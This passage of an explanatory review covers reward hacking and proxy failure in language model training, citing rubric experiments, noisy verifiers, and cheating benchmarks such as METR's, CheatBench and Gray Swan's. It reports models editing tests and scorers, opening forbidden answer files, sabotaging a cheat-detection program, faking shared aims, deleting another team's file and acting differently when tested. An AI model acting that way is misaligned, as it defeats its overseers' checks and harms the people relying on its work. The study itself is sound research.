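On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weak checker scored highest at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement, even though the weak checker's own score kept rising. The model trained with the strong checker was still improving on HealthBench at the end of training.

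The strong checker did not correct the flaws in the rubric. The three judges preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original's on 86 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78 per cent when they did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers were 1.1 points more complete, but 0.9 points less accurate, 1.1 less relevant and 2.9 less concise. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should contain, so training mostly rewarded adding content and did little to discourage mistakes.

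A rubric like this is close to a subset proxy, and the result is what supporters of the third view would predict. Improving the checker still reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.3 points to 1.0 in medicine and from 1.7 to 0.3 in science. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring a random selection of the rubric's items during training, so that the rubric acts like an ensemble of smaller ones. This makes any one item harder to exploit, but it doesn't add items missing from the rubric.

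Mahmoud and colleagues also found a possible way to tell when to stop training. They had the model write answers with the rubric provided, then calculated how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood stopped improving within 100 training steps of the point where the judges' score peaked. Such a signal would be very useful to supporters of the fifth view, because it can be calculated without access to the true utility. But the evidence comes from one training run in each setting, and the judges were AI systems that may share some of the checkers' mistakes.

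Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed almost the same pattern of exploitation as the one with 7 billion. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists earlier findings that reward hacking gets worse, improves or stays about the same in larger models. The experiments with language models therefore give little support to the idea that size alone makes proxy failure worse. Longer training against a weak measure makes it worse much more consistently.

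### Answers a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check a model's answers, which should leave less room for error. Training a model on the results of these checks is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Checkers still make mistakes, and *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two conflicting accounts of how those mistakes affect training. One is that training still works despite a good deal of checker error, and any reward hacking comes from habits the model already had, while the other is that training amplifies the hacking.

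Both can be right, because random and systematic errors have different effects. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the checker's mistakes as chance. Suppose it accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 20 per cent of right ones. Then

pass rate = 0.1 + 0.7 × accuracy

A method that is right 60 per cent of the time passes 52 per cent of the time, and one that is right 40 per cent of the time passes 38 per cent. The gap shrinks, which slows learning, but the better method still scores higher. Cai and colleagues improved training by using the error rates to correct the reward.

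The formula no longer holds if the checker always accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, because a model can then raise its score by producing more of that kind. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that systematic errors could slow training, stop the model from improving, or make its performance collapse, depending on the type of error. The overall error rate was not enough to predict which of these would happen.

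The effect of optimisation also depends on how the model behaves before training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) compared the checker's acceptance rate with true correctness in a controlled experiment. When the initial share of wrongly accepted answers was 0.5, acceptance rose and correctness fell from the start, but when it was 0.1, both rose throughout. The study also constructed several accounts of which accepted answers were correct, and all of them fitted the same training record, so a developer who sees only the checker's verdicts can't tell them apart.

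A model can also pass a check without doing the task, even when the checker makes no errors about the answers. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some models instead listed each train's direction separately, which passed the check without stating any rule. GPT-5 and Olmo3, which were trained on checkable answers, did this, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which had no such training, did not. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that the training caused the behaviour.

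### A test with an exact true reward

Most of these experiments use a larger model's judgement as the measure of what is truly good. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this by choosing a task in which a computer can calculate the true reward exactly. A program allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as who is asking and which tool they want to use. A language model with 4 billion parameters must state the decision and cite the features that explain it. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so the researchers could work out every correct explanation.

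Apart from penalties for excessive length and wrong decisions, the true reward is

2 × P × R / (P + R)

where P is the share of the cited features that matter, and R is the share of the features needed for an explanation that the model cites. If three features determine a decision and the model cites exactly those, it scores 1. If it cites eight features including those three, R is still 1 but P is 3/8, and it scores 0.55.

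Arunkumar and colleagues trained the model on the true reward and on several flawed ones. Before training, they estimated how often each reward would favour the worse of two explanations. The model's true reward was 0.73 at the start.

| What the reward checked | Chance of favouring the worse explanation | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward | 0% | 0.84 and 0.91 (two runs) |
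| The true reward, with some similar features treated as the same | 3% | 0.84 |
| Whether the model cited every feature needed | 13% | 0.69 |
| Whether the cited features were enough to fix the decision | 21% | 0.67 |
| Whether the decision was right | 50% | 0.71 |

Two of the proxies ignored padding, which is citing features that don't matter. The model learned to cite more features, and the true reward fell while both proxies rose above 0.9. The reward for a correct decision was the least informative proxy, but it did less damage. The model already got nearly every decision right, so it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

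This is the clearest support for the second view among the experiments. The same model under similar training got better, got worse or hardly changed, depending on the proxy. The researchers could largely predict which would happen by examining the proxy in advance and running a short trial. However, examining the proxy required the true reward, which designers usually lack.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the test with other models and settings. In all ten repeat runs, training on the reward that checked whether the cited features were enough gave a worse result than training on the true reward, and in seven the difference exceeded two standard errors. The size of the difference varied too much to estimate. These comparisons do not establish proxy failure, because a model can improve and still do worse than one trained on the true reward.

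### What to measure next

Nobody yet knows how often the proxies developers use in practice would fail in the most capable current systems. Researchers choose the proxy flaws in these experiments partly because those flaws are interesting, and the models they train are much smaller than the leading ones.

A better experiment would begin with a set of tasks whose true reward a computer can calculate exactly. Developers who don't know that calculation would write proxy rewards using their usual methods. Researchers would use each proxy reward to train models ranging from small ones to the most capable available. They would repeat every run several times and continue training well past the point where a developer would normally stop.

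For each model and reward, researchers would record the highest true reward, when it occurred, and the change in true reward from start to end. If the third view is right, the share of rewards that leave the model worse than it began should rise steadily with capability, and careful design should only delay the rise. That share should stay low among rewards that passed a check in advance if the second view is right. The timing of the peaks would show whether a limit chosen on small models is still safe for large ones.

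Developers least need a proxy for tasks with an exact answer, so the researchers would have to add some open-ended tasks, such as medical advice. They would also have to pay experts to judge a sample of answers from every stage of training, without telling them which stage each answer came from.

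## Do AI systems that understand the task still work for the score?

Unlike the traffic agent that kept its car on the slip road, current language models have plenty of information about why people drive. If a school asked one for higher grades, the model could explain that the school probably wants its students to learn, and that ten hours of exam drill won't achieve this. Some people conclude that writing down the true utility is no longer the main obstacle. Others reply that a system can know what people want and still pursue something else if its training rewarded that.

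### Knowing an aim and acting on it

Matthew Barnett made the optimistic case in a 2023 online essay, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Earlier writers on AI risk had expected it to be very hard to produce a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones as reliably as a person does. Barnett argued that GPT-4 was already close to being such a function, since people could describe an outcome to it and get a sensible judgement back. He thought it important that people could read and check these judgements, because knowledge buried inside a system would be much less useful. He claimed only that one part of AI alignment had turned out easier than expected, not that the whole problem was solved.

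Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the writers Barnett criticised, answered that he had never expected a highly capable system to misunderstand people. He thinks the hard part is getting what people value into the system's preferences, and a system that predicts people's judgements accurately may still not care about them. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) similarly argues that people exploit loopholes in rules they understand perfectly well, so greater intelligence probably won't stop AI models from doing the same.

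Barnett and Yudkowsky are largely making different claims. Barnett claims that a model can estimate the true utility, and Yudkowsky claims that its actions may not follow that estimate. Developers could try to make the actions follow the estimate by using the model's judgement as the reward in training. But training would then optimise against that judgement, as happened with the reward models whose scores kept rising while the gold score fell. So the practical question is how often a model does something it judges people would not want.

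### What reward does to a system

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training a system with reward does not necessarily make it aim at reward, contrary to an assumption behind much of this debate. After the system acts, the training algorithm adjusts its network so that whatever computation produced a rewarded action becomes more likely in similar situations. The network may never receive the reward as an input. It will come to aim at reward only if computations about reward helped produce the actions that earned it.

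A child whose teacher praises her for setting out her working neatly may keep doing so for the rest of her life without any particular wish for praise, because the praise strengthened a habit. In the same way, a model rewarded for correct proofs might learn to seek correct proofs rather than reward.

If Turner is right, a system trained on a flawed measure need not behave like the ideal maximisers in the theorems of the third view. It may never search for the one state that the measure overrates. But his argument doesn't show that the system will learn the intended aim either. If the system earned reward in training by reading an answer key, training made it more likely to read answer keys. A designer still has to choose the measure well, but now because it determines which habits the system develops in the situations it actually meets.

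A system with narrow habits should cheat only in ways that resemble those that were rewarded, while a system that aims at the score should also find new ways. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which agents trained in deliberately flawed environments attacked other organisations' systems, in simulation, for a higher reward. That looks more like aiming at the score than following a narrow habit. However, the researchers had set out to create such a system, so the experiment shows that training can produce one, but not that it usually does.

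### Models that know better

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, published some of the clearest early evidence that models cheat knowingly. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. METR had tried out the tasks on people beforehand to make sure the instructions were clear. OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 per cent of runs on a set of AI research tasks, where it could see how the scoring worked, and in under 1 per cent of runs on a larger set of software tasks. When METR asked o3 whether its behaviour matched what the user had intended, it consistently answered no.

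This makes it unlikely that the models simply misunderstood the task. But a question like METR's is leading, and a model that can condemn an action afterwards may have taken it without considering whether it was wrong.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that all five leading models it tested cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). It ran each model 475 times. When AISI asked the models about the cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often called it allowed, which AISI thought might sometimes reflect a genuine misunderstanding. The stronger models were no more likely to cheat than the weaker ones, and AISI attributed the differences between models to how developers had trained and aligned them.

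In one CheatBench episode, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After a checker had rejected seven of its designs, it found where a colleague's designs were stored. According to the summary of its reasoning, using them would misrepresent its abilities, so it should not look at them, yet its next command opened the file. This is a single case, but the model made the judgement before it acted and without anyone prompting it, so the evidence does not depend on asking it afterwards.

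Cheating has also made it harder to measure what models can do. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, the estimate ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR did find some comfort in OpenAI having detected and disclosed the cheating, much of which was fairly overt.

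In several incidents in 2026, AI agents being tested went outside their test environments and interfered with other organisations' computers. The 2026 forum post *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* argues that cheating has done little harm mainly because people have so far given these systems small jobs.

### What else a model learns when cheating pays

An experiment published by researchers at Anthropic in November 2025 suggests that a model can learn much more from a flawed score than how to exploit it, which could make the score more damaging. The researchers gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's own coding tasks, where those cheats worked.

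The model learned to cheat, and at about the point where it was cheating successfully in more than 2 per cent of attempts, it also began to do worse on all six of the researchers' tests for other kinds of bad behaviour. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the program about 12 per cent of the time. Standard safety training afterwards improved its behaviour in ordinary conversations, but much of the problem remained when it worked as an agent.

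The researchers then repeated the training with one extra line in the instructions telling the model that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated almost every time, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

The two versions of the model took much the same actions and received the same rewards, yet they learned different things. This fits Turner's argument that the reward alone doesn't determine which goals a system develops. The researchers think the model had already learned to associate cheating with other kinds of misconduct from the text it was first trained on, and that this association no longer applied when the instructions allowed cheating.

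The result is a problem for Barnett's side, because the model's understanding of what people wanted did not prevent the harm. That understanding seems to have helped the harm spread, because the model was learning to do things it could recognise as wrong. However, one honest sentence about the task removed most of the harm, and it worked only because the model understood it. The researchers also designed the experiment to make cheating likely, by supplying the methods of cheating and choosing tasks on which those methods succeeded. Ordinary training may lead to this result much less often.

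### How much a plain instruction helps

Tests of current models give very different rates of cheating. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) lets models take natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found rates from 0 to 13.9 per cent across 13 models. *BAITBENCH* (2026), by Prasad and colleagues, planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and agents took them in 57.1 per cent of runs. Using these shortcuts broke no stated rule, so some people would hesitate to call it cheating.

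If a model cheats because it has misread the task, telling it not to cheat should help a lot. Tests of this have had mixed results. Prasad and colleagues found that instructions barely helped. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tried three sets of instructions with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest set cut the average rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more when told not to. With no such instructions, the models passed an average of 41.5 per cent of the tasks, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating.

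CheatBench, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, shows that models differ widely in whether they cheat. The context of each task, such as a job interview or a tournament, makes clear that the agent should do its own work. A file or log then points to something like a finished answer, and the agent cheats if it opens that answer. Phan and colleagues also ran the tasks with one of two short reminders added.

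| Reminder | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 47.4 | 46.0 | 36.7 |
| To do its own work | 79.6 | 4.2 | 16.3 | 22.0 |
| Not to cheat | 58.9 | 2.8 | 13.1 | 17.0 |

(The scores are averages over ten categories, in per cent. In nine of them the score is the share of tasks or runs with cheating. The tenth measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards what the user wants to hear.)

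Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about as often with an instruction to submit its own work as without one, and it could not reasonably have misread that instruction. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is harder to interpret. It may not have realised that the tasks called for independent work until someone said so, in which case it only needed a better specification. Or it may have realised this from the start but given the expectation little weight until the reminder made it explicit. Astra did ignore at least the spirit of some quite explicit instructions. Two of the tasks, factoring a number and finding numbers that add up to a target, already banned computing with code, and without a reminder Astra cheated in every run of both, either by breaking the ban or by reading the answers. With a reminder, the rate fell to 5 per cent.

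Phan and colleagues found a clearer case of poor specification in someone else's test. Under its instructions, models had to show they could beat the best chess programs. No language model can do this by its own play, so using a chess engine could be a fair reading of the instructions. When Phan and colleagues changed one sentence to make the test about playing "with other players", Astra's cheating rate fell from 90 to 15 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30 to zero. Each figure comes from only 20 games.

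Mantas Mazeika, a co-author of CheatBench, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that plain instructions can sometimes keep cheating under control. The advice is useful, but users leave most of what they expect unsaid. A system that behaves well only after a reminder still depends on them to complete the specification.

### Why two tests give 47 per cent and 0.8 per cent

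In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published a much lower figure, 0.8 per cent, for a later version of Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on what it calls ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. An agent that cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would get the same score.

CheatBench's figure for GPT-6 Astra was 47.4 per cent, or 48.2 per cent in the launch results that Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported. The two tests therefore measured different versions of the model. They also share three agents, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives Gray Swan's rates for them.

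| Agent | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 62.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 0.8% |

All three agents cheated less in Gray Swan's test, so the design of the tests explains part of the gap. To estimate how much, we can compare the odds of cheating, meaning the number of cheating runs for every honest one. The odds in Gray Swan's test were between 29 and 57 per cent of those in CheatBench. If the same held for GPT-6 Astra, its rate of 47.4 per cent would fall to between 21 and 34 per cent in Gray Swan's test. That accounts for roughly 30 to 60 per cent of the gap between 47.4 and 0.8 per cent, and changes to the model would have to explain the rest.

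A change this large between versions is plausible. Claude Opus 5 averaged 48.8 per cent across the nine CheatBench categories that involve actions, and its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged about 11 per cent, although the two did not attempt exactly the same examples.

The estimate wrongly assumes, though, that a change of test affects every agent to a similar degree. A one-sentence reminder nearly eliminated cheating by GPT-6 Astra but hardly affected Gemini 3.8 Flash. If Gray Swan's instructions state the rules more plainly than CheatBench's, GPT-6 Astra might have scored only a few per cent on Gray Swan's test too, and the newer version might be little better. The software that connects a model to its tools also affects the cheating rate. When Phan and colleagues replaced Meta's own software with a general-purpose program, Muse Spark 1.3's rate rose from 41.6 to 96.6 per cent.

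The tests also put agents in different situations. In much of CheatBench, honest work can't earn the best result. The checker for one jigsaw task rejects the true number of pieces and accepts only a planted number, and the protein checker accepts only planted designs. The agents don't know this, and their honest attempts keep failing while a finished answer is readily available. CheatBench therefore measures what agents do under strong temptation, and its rates are probably much higher than those in everyday use.

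Gray Swan's test covers a wider range of misconduct. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. An agent could do this through carelessness, without trying to raise its score. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them and make the test itself a target, but this also prevents outsiders from judging how strong the temptation to cheat is.

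A low rate could also mean that the model recognised the test. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra was remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raised concern that it might behave well only during tests. CheatBench offers little support for this idea. Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated in 74.6 per cent of runs, compared with 62.3 per cent for the others. But an agent has to notice the opportunity to cheat before it can either take it or suspect a test, which would raise the first figure. A model could also suspect a test without writing this down.

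### What would settle the question

No rate of cheating can settle the dispute by itself, because two quite different models could have the same one:

P(cheats) = P(thinks it acceptable) × P(cheats | thinks it acceptable) + P(thinks it unacceptable) × P(cheats | thinks it unacceptable)

Suppose two models each take shortcuts in 47 per cent of tasks. The first takes a shortcut whenever it considers it acceptable, and only then, so it needs clearer instructions. The second considers every shortcut unacceptable but still takes some, so it needs different training rather than a better understanding of the task.

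Researchers could test whether a model that understands a task still works for the score by giving one copy the task instructions and a description of the shortcut, and asking whether the user would accept it. Another copy would do the task without seeing that question. Researchers would then measure how often the second copy takes shortcuts that the first calls unacceptable. If the rate is close to zero in the best models, even when shortcuts would raise the score, Barnett's side is right about those models, and the remaining work is mostly to specify what one wants. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, researchers would need about 300 independent runs with no unacceptable shortcuts.

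Giving the same tasks to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with and without a reminder, would show how much of the gap between the two published figures comes from the model. The tasks should include some shortcuts unlike any that could have earned reward in training. An agent that takes only familiar shortcuts has probably learned a set of habits, as Turner's argument would suggest, while one that also finds and uses unfamiliar ones is probably aiming at the score.

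Developers would have to provide the last piece of evidence, since only they can repeat the training. They could train copies of one model on the same tasks, some with a scorer that cheating can fool and some with a scorer that catches it, without teaching any of the copies how to cheat. If understanding the task were enough to prevent cheating, the copies trained with the weak scorer would not exploit its flaws. The developers would then need to compare the copies on real work, which a model is less likely to treat as a test, and ask the people who assigned the work whether they got what they wanted.
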